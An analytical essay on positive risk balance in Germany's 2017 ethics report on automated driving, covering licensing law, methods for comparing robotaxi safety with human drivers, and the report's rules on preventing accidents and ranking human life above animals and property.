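# Positive risk balance and the licensing of automated vehicles in Germany's 2017 ethics report

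## The commission, the state's duty to protect and the licensing rule

In 2016 Germany's transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed a commission of 14 experts to write ethical guidelines for self-driving cars. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) completed its report in June of the following year. The second and third of the report's 20 rules cover licensing, which is official permission to use an automated driving system on public roads. The commission held that licensing such a system is justifiable only if the system is expected to cause less harm than human driving. In the English edition, the term for this condition is "positive balance of risks"; the usual term today is positive risk balance.

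Udo Di Fabio, a professor of public law in Bonn and a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the commission. Its members included lawyers, philosophers, computer scientists, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, the president of the motoring club ADAC and the head of the national consumer federation. Two members came from car makers. Renata Jungo Brüngger sat on Daimler's board of management, and Ulrich Eichhorn ran research and development at VW. The commission first met on 30 September 2016. It held five plenary sessions at the ministry in Berlin, split the work among five working groups, questioned outside experts in January 2017 and went for test drives in experimental cars. The commission described its work as independent. A sceptic about the industry seats could point to rule 2, which calls for "at least a diminution in harm" without specifying how large, though rule 11 obliges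 manufacturers to keep improving systems they have already sold.

Engineers usually rank driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, on a scale from the engineering association SAE International. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains the levels. At Level 0 the driver does everything. At Levels 1 and 2 the car helps with speed, steering or both, and the driver stays in charge. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain situations and the driver may look away, but the car may signal the driver to take over, usually with a few seconds' warning. A Level 4 car needs no driver under defined conditions and can bring itself to a safe stop when it reaches its limits. A Level 5 car needs no driver anywhere. A system's operating domain is the set of roads, speeds and conditions in which it is designed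 to drive itself.

The commission concentrated on Levels 4 and 5, neither of which was on the market in 2017, and it admitted that it was relying on assumptions about future technology. A Level 3 vehicle has a licensed human behind the wheel as a fallback, but a Level 4 vehicle may not, so the official who approves a Level 4 system is in effect deciding who may drive.

The commission's report and the Road Traffic Act use the same German terms differently. In the report, *hochautomatisiert* ("highly automated") means Level 3 and *vollautomatisiert* ("fully automated") means Level 4, which the English edition mostly translates as "conditionally" and "highly" automated. In the Act, both German words cover only Level 3, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. The federal government proposed in early 2026 to replace them with the single word "automated".

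### Rules 1 to 3 as an argument

The 20 rules fill four pages. In the much longer discussion that follows, the Ethics Commission gave reasons and examples and recorded the points on which it could not agree. Neither part is law. The discussion opens by treating licensing as a "risk decision". The commission weighed fewer accidents, time saved and mobility for people who cannot drive against the dangers of mixed traffic, malfunctions in connected systems and outside attacks. It thought that at first sight the advantages outweigh the dangers "from a purely utilitarian point of view", but then asked how far people should hand themselves over to their own machines, a question that this weighing cannot answer.

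Rules 1 to 3 are more compact. The commission set them side by side without spelling out every link, but they can be read as one argument:

1. The first purpose of automated driving is to make the roads safer for everyone on them. Greater mobility and other benefits come second.
2. Protecting people outranks all other considerations of utility.
3. Licensing is therefore justifiable only if a system promises at least some reduction in harm compared with human driving.
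4. Public authorities must license the systems and monitor them.
5. Technically unavoidable residual risk does not stand in the way of introduction if the balance is positive.

The second step rules out accepting a net increase in harm in exchange for greater mobility. A driverless taxi that gave blind and frail people a freedom they had never had, but injured slightly more people than the human traffic it replaced, would fail under rule 2, even if a simple sum of benefits favoured it.

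The third step follows from the second only if society already accepts the harm that human drivers do, a premise that the commission left unstated. Without it, the obvious conclusion from putting people's protection strictly first would be to ban cars, whoever drives them, rather than to compare automated systems with human drivers. Most people would grant the premise, but it does not follow from the priority of human safety.

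The word "promises" also matters, because when a system is licensed nobody knows how it will perform over millions of kilometres. The authority has to judge a forecast, which is why rule 3 requires monitoring as well as licensing. How to measure the risk balance, and against which drivers, is a separate problem.

The fifth step requires that the balance be positive and, separately, that the remaining risk be technically unavoidable. Suppose a maker's cars crash a third less often than human drivers, but the maker has left out an affordable sensor that would prevent many of the remaining crashes. The balance is positive, but the risk from omitting the sensor is avoidable, and on the wording of rule 3 the positive balance does not excuse it. Rule 11 is less strict. It requires improvements where they are technically possible "and reasonable", which allows cost to be considered.

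### What the state is responsible for

The German and English versions of rule 3 differ on what the state is responsible for. In the German text, which the federal government sent to parliament in August 2017 with its own action plan (Bundesregierung, 2017), the public authorities bear the *Gewährleistungsverantwortung*, or guarantee responsibility, for the "Einführung und Zulassung" (introduction and licensing) of automated systems. The German sentence does not contain the word "safety", but the English edition makes the public sector "responsible for guaranteeing the safety" of the systems introduced and licensed.

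German administrative lawyers use the term for services such as railways and telecommunications, which the state once ran and private companies now largely provide. The state sets the conditions, supervises the companies and steps in if the service fails. In the case of cars, manufacturers are responsible for building safe systems, and the authorities are responsible for a sound procedure of approval and control. The English wording could wrongly suggest that the state guarantees the result.

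Suppose an approved shuttle kills a cyclist through a fault no reasonable test would have found. The English sentence, read literally, implies that a guarantee has been broken. Under the German wording, the authority has failed only if it approved the shuttle on weak evidence or ignored later warnings. The German reading fits the rest of the report better, because rule 3 itself allows for residual risk and rule 10 spreads accountability across manufacturers, operators and the public bodies that take infrastructure, policy and legal decisions.

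A stronger obligation may underlie guarantee responsibility. Article 2(2) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, gives everyone a right to life and physical integrity. On its face, the article restrains the state from harming people. But since its first abortion judgment in 1975, the Federal Constitutional Court has held that the state must also protect life from harm by others, a duty known as the duty to protect (*Schutzpflicht*). This duty applies to licensing because a licence permits a danger that private parties create. In a 1979 decision on the Mülheim-Kärlich nuclear power station, the court held that the state takes on a share of the responsibility for such a plant's dangers by licensing it.

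The court had dealt with the limits of this duty a year earlier, in the Kalkar decision of August 1978. A man living near a planned fast breeder reactor at Kalkar had challenged its construction permit, and an administrative court asked whether the Atomic Energy Act could constitutionally allow such reactors. The Constitutional Court upheld the act because it already demanded the best possible precautions and let authorities license a plant only if the state of science and technology made damage practically impossible. Requiring absolute certainty, it said, would misjudge the limits of human knowledge and rule out almost any licensing of technology. The uncertainty that remains beyond the threshold of "practical reason" is a residual risk that citizens have to bear together.

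Rule 3 plainly resembles the Kalkar decision, and a commission led by a former constitutional judge will have known the case. But the link is an interpretation, because rule 3 cites neither Kalkar nor Article 2(2). The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving did cite the constitution on other matters, such as human dignity and animals, and it used the phrase "protective mandate" only for the security of IT systems and the protection of data.

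The commission borrowed the vocabulary of nuclear law, but its test also differs in substance. In Kalkar, residual risk meant an accident so remote that practical reason could set it aside. Road deaths are not remote. More than 3,000 people died on German roads in 2016, and a fleet of automated cars that halved the figure would still predictably kill over 1,500 people a year. Kalkar on its own would not excuse those deaths. If rule 3 excuses them, it does so because more people would die without the automated cars.

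Seen as an application of the duty to protect, the rule can support licensing automated cars as well as restricting them. The state owes protection equally to the pedestrian whom an automated car might hit and to the pedestrian whom a tired human driver will hit if no automated car replaces that driver. The Constitutional Court gives the legislature wide discretion in meeting the duty, so it is hard to derive from Article 2(2) either a ban on automated cars or a right to have them licensed. The commission touched on the second possibility in rule 6, where it allowed that introducing such systems may be ethically required.

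### Human drivers, lifts and airbags

An obvious objection is that this rule holds machines to a standard the state does not set for people. Germany gives driving licences to 18-year-olds, who crash more often than experienced drivers. If each new driver had to promise less harm than the drivers already on the road, most novices would fail.

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving did not take up the objection in this form, but its discussion of drivers who override their cars suggests an answer. The commission held that human autonomy includes making objectively unreasonable choices, such as driving aggressively, and it wrote that no ethical rule "always places safety before freedom". Refusing a person a licence therefore takes away a freedom, which software does not have to lose. This reply is right about software but overlooks the passengers. Refusing to license an automated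 vehicle also takes a freedom from people who cannot drive, and a more basic one than the freedom to drive fast.

Scale is a second reason to treat the two differently. A novice's mistakes affect only that person's driving and become rarer with practice, whereas one approval can put the same software, with the same error, into a thousand cars. I think this is the better argument, but it supports caution at the start, with small fleets and close monitoring, more than a permanently higher standard, because a manufacturer can also correct the error in all the cars at once.

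Neither reply helps the person on the crossing, for whom it makes no difference who or what was driving. A system might drive better than most novices but somewhat worse than the average driver. If mainly novices would use it, refusing the licence would lead to more deaths, and the duty to protect would count against the refusal. Rule 2 compares the system with "human driving" without specifying whose. The objection therefore does not defeat the rule, but it shows how much the rule's result depends on the human baseline, the human performance with which the system is compared.

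The commission compared automated vehicles with the electronically controlled lift, which it said had eliminated jobs and made people afraid of system failures but is now one of the safest means of mass transport, despite occasional malfunctions. It used the example only to show that scepticism about a new technology is normal and should not be dismissed as naive. The example is weaker as an argument for accepting residual risk, because a lift moves in a closed shaft and endangers mainly the people who chose to step into it, whereas a car shares the street with children, cyclists and others who never agreed to the risk. It was also chosen with hindsight, from among the technologies that turned out well.

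The airbag comparison is more exact. When an airbag inflates wrongly and kills someone, the commission argued, the death remains a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything that could reasonably be expected to reduce the risk. On this view, a device can be permissible to install even if, in rare cases, it wrongs someone. Rule 3 depends on this reasoning, which allows the state to license a system without declaring its future victims acceptable. The comparison is again weakest for bystanders. An airbag mostly endangers the same people it protects, and each of them can regard the risk as something accepted in return for a benefit. A pedestrian benefits from an automated car only if it makes the street safer for pedestrians too, and an overall positive balance does not guarantee that.

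### From the rules to a permit

Germany's first statute on automated driving began as a government bill of February 2017 to amend the Road Traffic Act. The bill predated the commission's report by four months and did not result from the commission's work. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, it opened the way for Level 3 systems. Such a system must let the driver override it at any time, recognise when a human has to take over and warn the driver early enough.

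Germany allowed Level 4 driving through a 2021 amendment, often called the Act on Autonomous Driving, and an implementing regulation in 2022. The 2021 act also put the priority of human life into the statute. A driverless car may operate only in a defined area that the authorities have approved, and a human "technical supervisor" must be able to switch off the driving function from outside or approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes. The car must not carry out a manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people. When it reaches its limits or loses its radio link, it must stop in as safe a place as possible with its hazard lights on.

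According to Kizilirmak (2026), in *Robotaxis in Deutschland*, there are four permissions for a commercial service, and the operator needs all four. A fifth kind of permit covers trials.

| Permission | What it covers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Operating permit | The vehicle and its driving system | Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) |
| Operating area | The streets where the vehicle may drive itself | The competent authority of the federal state |
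| Registration | Admission of the individual vehicle to traffic | The local registration office |
| Passenger transport permit | Carrying passengers commercially | The competent passenger transport authority |
| Testing permit | Trials of systems still in development | KBA |

The approval of an operating area comes closest to a human driving test. In June 2026 the TÜV association, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, staged a simulated approval drive in Berlin with a research car from the Technical University of Munich. AUTO BILD's *Autonomes Fahren* described the drive as a robotaxi taking its driving licence.

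Taking a permit away follows the general law of administrative procedure unless a special rule applies. The competent authority can withdraw a permit that was unlawful from the start. It can revoke a lawful one on specified grounds, for example when later facts would have justified a refusal and the public interest would suffer without revocation. The competent authority appears to be the KBA for the vehicle and the state authority for the streets. Everyday monitoring falls largely on private parties. The keeper of a Level 4 vehicle must maintain it regularly and check it every day before it sets out, and the technical supervisor monitors its operation. This is guarantee responsibility in the German sense, in which private parties do the work under rules that the state has set and can enforce.

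Under European law, the KBA can grant Level 4 vehicles an EU type approval, but so far only as a small series of up to 1,500 vehicles a year. The European Commission explained in 2022 that it wanted to gather experience with the first commercial vehicles before writing rules for larger numbers. This limit is sensible because the expected reduction in harm is a forecast, and if it proves wrong, fewer people will have been put at risk.

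One of the ethics commission's proposals has had less visible effect. In rule 8, the commission called for an independent public agency to learn systematically from experience with automated vehicles, and it suggested either a federal bureau for investigating their accidents or a federal office for their safety. In its action plan, the federal government promised something narrower: groundwork for a public institution to accompany the debate on dilemma situations, and a catalogue of traffic scenarios for a neutral body still to be chosen. Neither suggested office appears in the licensing procedure that the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages described in May 2026. Someone may still be doing this work, but if the KBA does it, the authority that approves a system also judges, after a crash, whether the approval was sound, even though rule 8 called for an independent agency.

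### Permits in 2026

On 27 April 2026 the KBA told the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages that no vehicle in Germany held a Level 4 operating permit. The KBA had approved two Level 3 systems, both for motorway-style driving in expensive saloons. The Mercedes-Benz system can drive at up to 95 km/h and the BMW system at up to 60 km/h, and each cost buyers about 6,000 euros extra. Early in 2026 both companies announced that they were dropping the systems, citing high costs and weak demand.

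Germany is still at the trial stage. In July the VW subsidiary MOIA opened rides in its self-driving minibuses to selected residents of Hamburg, with a safety driver on board, according to Radio Hamburg's *Moia bietet Fahrten mit selbstfahrenden Kleinbussen an* (2026). AutoTechInsight's *Momenta wins Germany-wide approval for Level 4 autonomous driving tests* describes the developer Momenta's nationwide permit as a testing permit. The American company Waymo plans test drives in Munich and a public service there by the end of 2027, according to WinFuture's *Waymo bestätigt Expansion nach München* (2026). In September Kizilirmak still found German Level 4 services mostly in trial or pilot operation, while more than 8,000 robotaxis were carrying paying passengers in over 20 cities in countries such as the United States and China.

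Kizilirmak regards the gap as an understandable result of a system that deliberately puts testing and proof of safety ahead of rapid growth. Politicians are less patient, and the federal government said in February that it wanted to speed up the move from pilots to regular service, although it had not yet decided where the planned model regions would be (Bundesregierung, *Modellregionen autonomes und vernetztes Fahren*, 2026). By November the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, was asking for larger model regions. Kellerhoff reported this in *9 Jahre Testmodus* (2026), after nine years of trials with self-driving buses and the end of two former showcase projects.

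The two Level 3 systems were approved and then failed with customers, so it would be premature to blame the licensing rule for the delay. According to studies and companies reviewed by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the main obstacle is the lack of internationally harmonised rules and technical standards, without which a manufacturer cannot sell the same system outside Germany in large enough numbers to recover its cost.

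## What a positive balance of risks means and how it can be shown

In rule 2, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving asked for a forecast of "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". If H_A is the expected harm with the automated system and H_H is the expected harm when people do the same driving, the balance is positive when H_A < H_H, however small the difference. In its discussion of liability, the commission added that automated functions must be "statistically safer than human drivers". The comparison is therefore between rates over many journeys, so a single severe crash does not decide it.

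Later authors often loosen the wording. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) defines positive risk balance as a computer driver being "no less safe" than a human and "ideally" safer. The Australian transport research centre iMOVE summarises the report's requirement of less harm as "fewer accidents", but harm may not fall if the remaining accidents are worse. *Methode zur Bewertung der Risikobilanz autonomer Fahrzeuge aus Kundensicht* (Potdevin and Nowotka, 2021) keeps to the original and requires a strictly better result than average human driving.

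A system that drives exactly as safely as people do would get a licence under the "no less safe" reading but not under the commission's wording. No real measurement will show an exact tie, so in practice the choice of wording mostly affects the burden of proof. Under the commission's stricter wording, a manufacturer whose data are inconclusive has not met the test.

### Two neighbouring tests

Engineering standards usually define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and positive risk balance is one way of arguing that a system has achieved it. ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise although nothing in the car is broken, lists both positive risk balance and a rule called GAMAB among the accepted arguments, according to Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. They illustrate positive risk balance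 with automatic emergency braking, which sometimes brakes for no reason, so the car behind may run into the braking car. On their reading of an example in the standard, the system is acceptable if it does not cause more rear-end collisions than it could prevent.

GAMAB stands for the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good", and comes from the railways. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) explains that GAMAB compares a new system with existing or previous ones, while positive risk balance compares the automated vehicle with a state-of-the-art vehicle driven by a human. A cheaper second-generation robotaxi that crashed slightly more often than the first generation, but still half as often as people, would have a positive risk balance and fail GAMAB. As automated cars become common,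 GAMAB will be the more demanding rule, and the commission's test will become easy to pass unless the authorities update the comparison.

### What the report leaves open

Rule 2 does not say which harms count. Engineers mostly compare deaths, but Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, argue for including major and minor injuries and perhaps property damage. The choice can reverse the result, because cautious robotaxis that brake abruptly may kill fewer people than human drivers do but have many more minor rear-end collisions. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that is hit from behind twice as often as human drivers but is never legally at fault. They would count those crashes too, and require the fleet to do better than human drivers both in the crashes it causes and in all crashes together.

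It is also unclear whether harm means harm per kilometre or total harm. If robotaxis cut deaths per kilometre by 20% but are so cheap that traffic grows by 30%, total deaths rise by 4%. Nearly everyone who works on the subject uses the rate per kilometre, which is the sensible measure for judging a driver. The commission's stated aim of reducing harm until it disappears fits total harm better.

Choosing the human baseline is harder still. An average taken from accident statistics includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, as well as the cars they drive. Potdevin and Nowotka deliberately use German figures from 2014, when few cars had driver assistance, to get close to purely human driving. Op den Camp and de Gelder make the opposite choice and use a state-of-the-art vehicle as the baseline. Koopman and Widen show why the choice matters with a case they call a risk subsidy. A manufacturer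 fits automatic emergency braking to all its automated cars, and their fatality rate is 10% below that of ordinary traffic. The whole gain comes from the brakes, and the computer driver makes the car more dangerous. The risk balance is therefore positive compared with the 2014 fleet but negative compared with the same car driven by a human. The second comparison is the right one for licensing a driving system, because the buyer could have had the brakes without the system.

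The type of road affects the risk of a fatal crash as much as the driver does. Koopman and Widen report that in Pennsylvania the fatality rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. A system that drives only on motorways in good weather will look very safe compared with a national average that includes country lanes in snow, so the comparison has to be with human driving in the system's own operating domain.

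Finally, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving asked but did not answer how much safer a system must be for society to accept it. Koopman and Widen cite research from 2018 in which people would tolerate a system four to five times as safe as a human driver, but it would have to be a hundred times as safe to be broadly accepted. They also cite a well-known argument from 2017 that a 10% improvement is enough to justify starting deployment. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (Rafe and Das, 2026) reviews research on why people want such large improvements. Most drivers think they are better than average, so "safer than the average driver" does not impress them, and harm done by a machine provokes more outrage than the same harm done by a person.

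A safety margin can serve two purposes, and only the first fits rule 2 comfortably. When the data are uncertain, a margin protects the public from a system that looks safer than human drivers but is actually more dangerous. A margin that exists only to satisfy public opinion leads to avoidable deaths. While the authorities wait for a car five times as safe as a human driver, a car twice as safe could already have halved the deaths in the traffic it replaced. The public's demand is still partly reasonable, because someone who drives soberly and carefully would be worse off with an automated car that is barely safer than the average driver.

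### Which driver the law has in mind

Legislators have filled some of these gaps in different ways. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) compares the German, EU, UN and British texts as they stood in early 2025.

| Text | Comparison | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 2 of the 2017 report | Human driving | Less harm |
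| German regulation of 2022, on operating areas | The risk typical of local traffic | No significant added danger to life and limb |
| German regulation of 2022, on test cases | Human-driven vehicles | Greater safety |
| UN Regulation No. 157 (Level 3) and EU Regulation 2022/1426 (Level 4) | A competently and carefully driven manual vehicle | No increase in overall risk |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Careful and competent human drivers | Equal or greater safety |

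The German regulation contains two different standards. A shuttle exactly as safe as local traffic would meet the condition for its operating area but fail the one for its tests. Only the test condition matches the commission's rule. As Nolte and colleagues point out, the regulation also requires the authority to revoke a permit if dangers to life and limb "cannot be ruled out". Read literally, this requirement is stricter than either standard and would prohibit every vehicle, since some residual risk always remains. They warn that manufacturers may need court cases to find out what the rules mean.

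The UN, EU and British rules require a system only to be as safe as the driver it is compared with, but they compare it with a better driver. Suppose that average drivers cause 100 serious crashes over a given distance and careful, competent drivers would cause 60. A system that causes 80 passes rule 2 and fails the other three. As with novice drivers, whether refusing the system would prevent harm depends on whether it would replace drunk drivers or cautious owners of expensive saloons.

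Using the careful driver as the standard also has a practical drawback, because no accident statistics exist for such a person. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe one attempt to fill this gap, in which expert assessors ride with human drivers and record their opinion of the driving. Researchers then use those judgements to set acceptable ranges for measures such as the distance to the car in front. So far they have tested the idea only for following another car on a motorway.

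### Why test drives cannot prove it

The obvious way to show a positive risk balance, driving the cars and counting fatal crashes, would take billions of kilometres. If fatal crashes happen independently and at a constant rate λ per kilometre, the chance of seeing none over a distance D is e^(−λD). To conclude with 95% confidence that a system's rate is below λ, e^(−λD) must be at most 0.05, so D must be at least about 3/λ. If the baseline is one fatal crash per 700 million km, which is realistic for cars on German motorways, the system must cover 2.1 billion km without a fatal crash. If one occurs, the required distance rises to about 3.3 billion km.

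Even a system that is really twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail, since it has only about a 22% chance of completing the 2.1 billion km without a fatal crash. Demonstrating a larger safety margin requires even more driving. Potdevin and Nowotka calculated that, from a baseline of three deaths among vehicle occupants per billion km, showing that a vehicle is 90% safer would take about 10 billion km without a death. A hundred identical vehicles driving day and night at 30 km/h would need about 380 years to cover that distance.

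The formula also depends on crashes being independent, and they may not be when vehicles share software. Koopman and Widen say that a faulty update, or a power cut that knocks out traffic lights, could affect hundreds of robotaxis at once.

### Forecasting the balance

Manufacturers cannot prove a positive risk balance by driving before licensing, so they have to calculate it. BMW has developed a method for this, and its engineers applied it, as an example, to a Level 3 motorway system that drives at up to 130 km/h and does not change lanes.

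The engineers begin with the human baseline, measured as the average distance between two crashes, d = m/n, where m is the distance driven in a year and n is the number of crashes. For fatal crashes involving cars on German motorways, d varied between 591 and 782 million km from 2015 to 2019. The engineers count every crash the system could influence, including some outside its operating domain, such as a crash at 180 km/h, which a car that never exceeds 130 km/h would not have. This is fair as a forecast of what will happen on the road. But a simple speed limiter would prevent the same crash, so the system gets credit for driving slowly as well as skilfully.

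The method sets the target by taking the five-year average distance between fatal crashes and adding two standard deviations, to allow for statistical variation. With an average of 700 million km and a standard deviation of 70 million (invented but plausible figures), the system would have to drive 840 million km between fatal crashes, which means about 17% less risk than the human average. The engineers recommend a further safety factor for uncertainty in the design. There is a precedent in medicine, where regulators may apply a factor of ten when setting doses.

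Simulation is the last step before release. Computer models of a human driver and of the automated system go through the same kinds of traffic many times, with varying traffic density, speed limits and numbers of lanes. The engineers estimate how often each type of situation arises and how often it ends in a crash, and weight the results by real accident statistics. In the example, total crashes fell by 31.8%. Collisions after another car cut in fell by 57.3%, and collisions at motorway entrances by only 11.5%.

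Some situations got worse with the system. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the example car brakes gently to a stop in its lane, which takes 18 seconds and about 325 metres from 130 km/h. Crashes increased when nobody took the wheel in this situation, which should be rare. At the end of a traffic jam and with a pedestrian crossing the motorway, the system did the same as or slightly worse than the human model, though the collisions with the pedestrian were less severe. Other cars also cut in more often, probably because the system leaves larger gaps.

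The 31.8% figure is only as reliable as the model of the human driver behind it, which outsiders cannot easily check. Potdevin and Nowotka offer a method that licensing authorities and vehicle owners can apply themselves. They derived dangerous situations from the 79 causes of accidents in the German police statistics and designed tests for driverless shuttles. Passing a situation that is risky for people counts in the vehicle's favour, and failing one that people manage easily counts against it. If the vehicle has a failure that no success can offset, they regard rule 2 as unmet. Passing every test suggests a positive balance but does not prove it, because the tests leave out dangers specific to machines.

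All of these methods leave considerable uncertainty at the time of licensing. Koopman and Wagner describe the problem as circular, because the uncertainty is a reason not to permit large-scale use, but only large-scale use can remove it. Their proposal, which fits the commission's word "promises" well, is to start with a reasonable, evidence-based expectation of safety, then monitor near misses as well as crashes and correct faults without waiting for deaths.

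### Evidence from the road

Robotaxis in the United States are beginning to provide real crash data. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driving without a human at the wheel, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same areas of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. These reductions are so large that no plausible change of baseline would eliminate them.

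Waymo's driving record is too short to show whether its fatality rate is lower than that of human drivers. According to Koopman and Widen, one person dies for every 74 million miles driven in the United States, so human drivers would have been expected to cause less than one death over the distance Waymo has driven. Koopman and Widen predicted in 2024 that evidence on injuries would arrive before evidence on deaths, because injuries are more common.

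A positive risk balance in the United States doesn't establish one in Germany, partly because German drivers may be safer than American ones. Britain has one death per 192 million miles, about 39% of the American rate. A robotaxi with half the American human fatality rate would therefore have a positive risk balance in Phoenix but a negative one in London. Waymo's serious-injury rate is low enough to give a positive balance even against a baseline as low as Britain's, if injuries follow the same ratio as deaths and the cars drive as well in a new country. The second condition is doubtful, because performance on a wide street grid in Arizona is weak evidence of how the cars would handle cyclists in Münster or a motorway without a speed limit. Only driving in Germany can show whether that condition holds.

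### When the gain goes to some and the risk to others

In a hypothetical town, ten people a year die in traffic, six in cars and four on foot. After automated cars replace human drivers, seven people a year die, two in cars and five on foot. The change saves three lives a year overall but makes walking more dangerous.

This system passes rule 2 as worded, because total harm has fallen. But the purpose of automated driving under rule 1 is to improve safety "for all road users", which suggests the system should fail. The commission required an equal reduction in risk for everyone as a condition for programming a car's behaviour in a crash, but not for licensing. Koopman and Widen think the public would reject such a transfer of risk, especially to people who are already vulnerable. They cite recommendation 1 of the European Commission's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), under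 which no category of road user should face a higher risk even if total harm falls.

If the licence were refused, one pedestrian a year would be spared, but four car occupants would die who could have lived. A rule that no group may ever be worse off also becomes impossible to satisfy if people are divided into enough groups, because deaths in some group will always rise by chance. In the invented town, five or more pedestrians would die in 37% of years even if the risk were unchanged. The objection therefore holds only if the increase in risk is real and foreseeable, which a single bad year does not show.

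If the cars do increase the risk to pedestrians, pedestrians have a stronger claim than the occupants, because they bear the risk without benefiting from the ride. But the authority rarely has to choose between the two groups. It can exclude the streets where the cars endanger pedestrians, or require lower speeds there, and still preserve most of the benefit for occupants. The authority has to choose only if no such restriction works, and in that case rule 2 doesn't protect pedestrians, because it counts total harm.

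Koopman and Widen's other objection concerns negligence. They imagine automated cars that cut pedestrian deaths by 90%, with every remaining death caused by a car rolling through a stop sign. An otherwise excellent record would not excuse a human driver in court for such a death, and they see no reason why it should excuse a manufacturer. Licensing and liability are separate, so the state can permit the cars and the manufacturer still has to answer for each crash. But rule 3 does not excuse these deaths, because they are avoidable. The software rolls through stop signs by design, and the manufacturer can change it.

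## Preventing accidents, and putting human life before animals and property

Rule 5 covers crashes that better software would prevent. The technology should prevent accidents wherever practically possible, and it must be designed so that critical situations do not arise. Rule 7, which puts human life before animals and property, applies only to hazards that remain unavoidable despite every technical precaution. A manufacturer therefore cannot use rule 7 to justify hitting a dog if the car would have stopped in time at a sensible speed.

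The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving listed several ways to prevent accidents. A manufacturer can limit the operating domain to traffic the system can control, fit better sensors and brakes, or have the car signal to people at risk. "Intelligent" roads can also help, for example by warning the car of a traffic jam hidden behind a hilltop. The car should also drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists.

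Suppose a child runs out 10 metres ahead of a car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s². The stopping distance is vt + v²/2a, where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. From 30 km/h the car stops after about 7 metres. From 50 km/h it needs about 16 metres, so it hits the child at roughly 36 km/h. Whether the car can stop in time therefore depends on the speed chosen before the child appeared.

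German law has adopted parts of rule 5. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), which implements the 2021 act, allows an authority to approve an operating area only if the vehicle can cope there on its own and the roads meet its technical requirements. When predicting what others will do, the vehicle must assume that moving vehicles can brake at up to 10 m/s², about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road. In practice, it has to leave enough distance to avoid hitting the car ahead if that car makes an emergency stop.

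### The tanker and the power grid

Rule 7 gives human life top priority in a "balancing of legally protected interests". It also requires systems, as far as technically feasible, to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents personal injury. The second requirement is broader than the first because it covers non-fatal injuries as well as deaths.

The commission acknowledged that a car that hits property to spare a person might cause a road tanker to spill its load or bring down the power grid of a metropolitan region. Either could hurt far more people than the collision the car avoided. The commission conceded that, to minimise injuries consistently, a system would have to estimate the consequences of property damage, including later injuries. It still kept the rule because it preferred a solution that engineers could build, and that would do the most to reduce accidents in most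 cases, to one that they could not yet build.

This is a good reason for a working rule. The counterexamples show only that a car can misjudge which manoeuvre will hurt people, not that property sometimes matters more than people. But this defence of the rule depends on the state of technology, so it weakens as the technology improves. A camera can read the orange warning plates on a fuel tanker, so a manufacturer whose car treats a marked tanker like any parked van can hardly claim that nothing better was feasible. The power grid is a harder case, because a car cannot see how much depends on a roadside cabinet.

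The German text leaves more room for such exceptions than the English one. In German, the commission's preference for property damage over injury is "grundsätzlich", which in legal usage normally means "in principle", with exceptions possible. The English edition has "always". Both versions give human life unconditional priority, so the German qualification applies only to the choice between injury and property damage. In its 2017 action plan, the German government dropped the qualification and promised binding rules that would "stets" (always) put avoiding personal injury before avoiding property damage.

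### A deer on the road

Rule 7 mentions animals and property together, but the commission's discussion separates them. People come first, then highly developed animals, then simple property damage. The commission reasoned that animals can suffer and therefore deserve protection, though not the same status as people. It cited three provisions:

- Article 20a of the Basic Law makes the protection of animals an aim of the state.
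- Section 90a of the Civil Code gives animals a status separate from things, although the rules on things still apply to them by analogy.
- Section 1 of the Animal Welfare Act protects animals from needless pain, suffering and harm.

These provisions support a special status for animals, but the commission devised the exact ranking itself. It did not define "highly developed", which presumably includes dogs and excludes wasps, but may or may not include pigeons. It also ranked animals above only "simple (calculable)" property damage, so a car should accept a dented bumper to spare a dog but need not destroy a railway signal box to do so.

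Suppose a deer steps onto a country road at dusk. Swerving into oncoming traffic would endanger people, so under rule 7 the car must stay in its lane even if the deer dies. If the road behind is empty, the car should brake hard. If a motorcyclist is following closely, braking hard endangers the rider, but hitting a large deer at speed endangers the car's occupants. Rule 7 does not resolve this conflict, because both choices put people at risk. Hitting a hare would not endanger the occupants, so the car should not brake hard with the rider close behind. The best answer to all these cases comes from rule 5, under which the car should drive more slowly at dusk where deer cross.

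The commission gave animals priority over property only if personal injury "can be ruled out". Read literally, this condition is never met, since even braking on an empty road might strain a passenger's neck. A car that did not brake for a dog because of this risk would follow the wording but defeat the rule's purpose. The commission must have meant that the car may ignore very small risks to people, but it did not specify how small.

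### Strict priority and small probabilities

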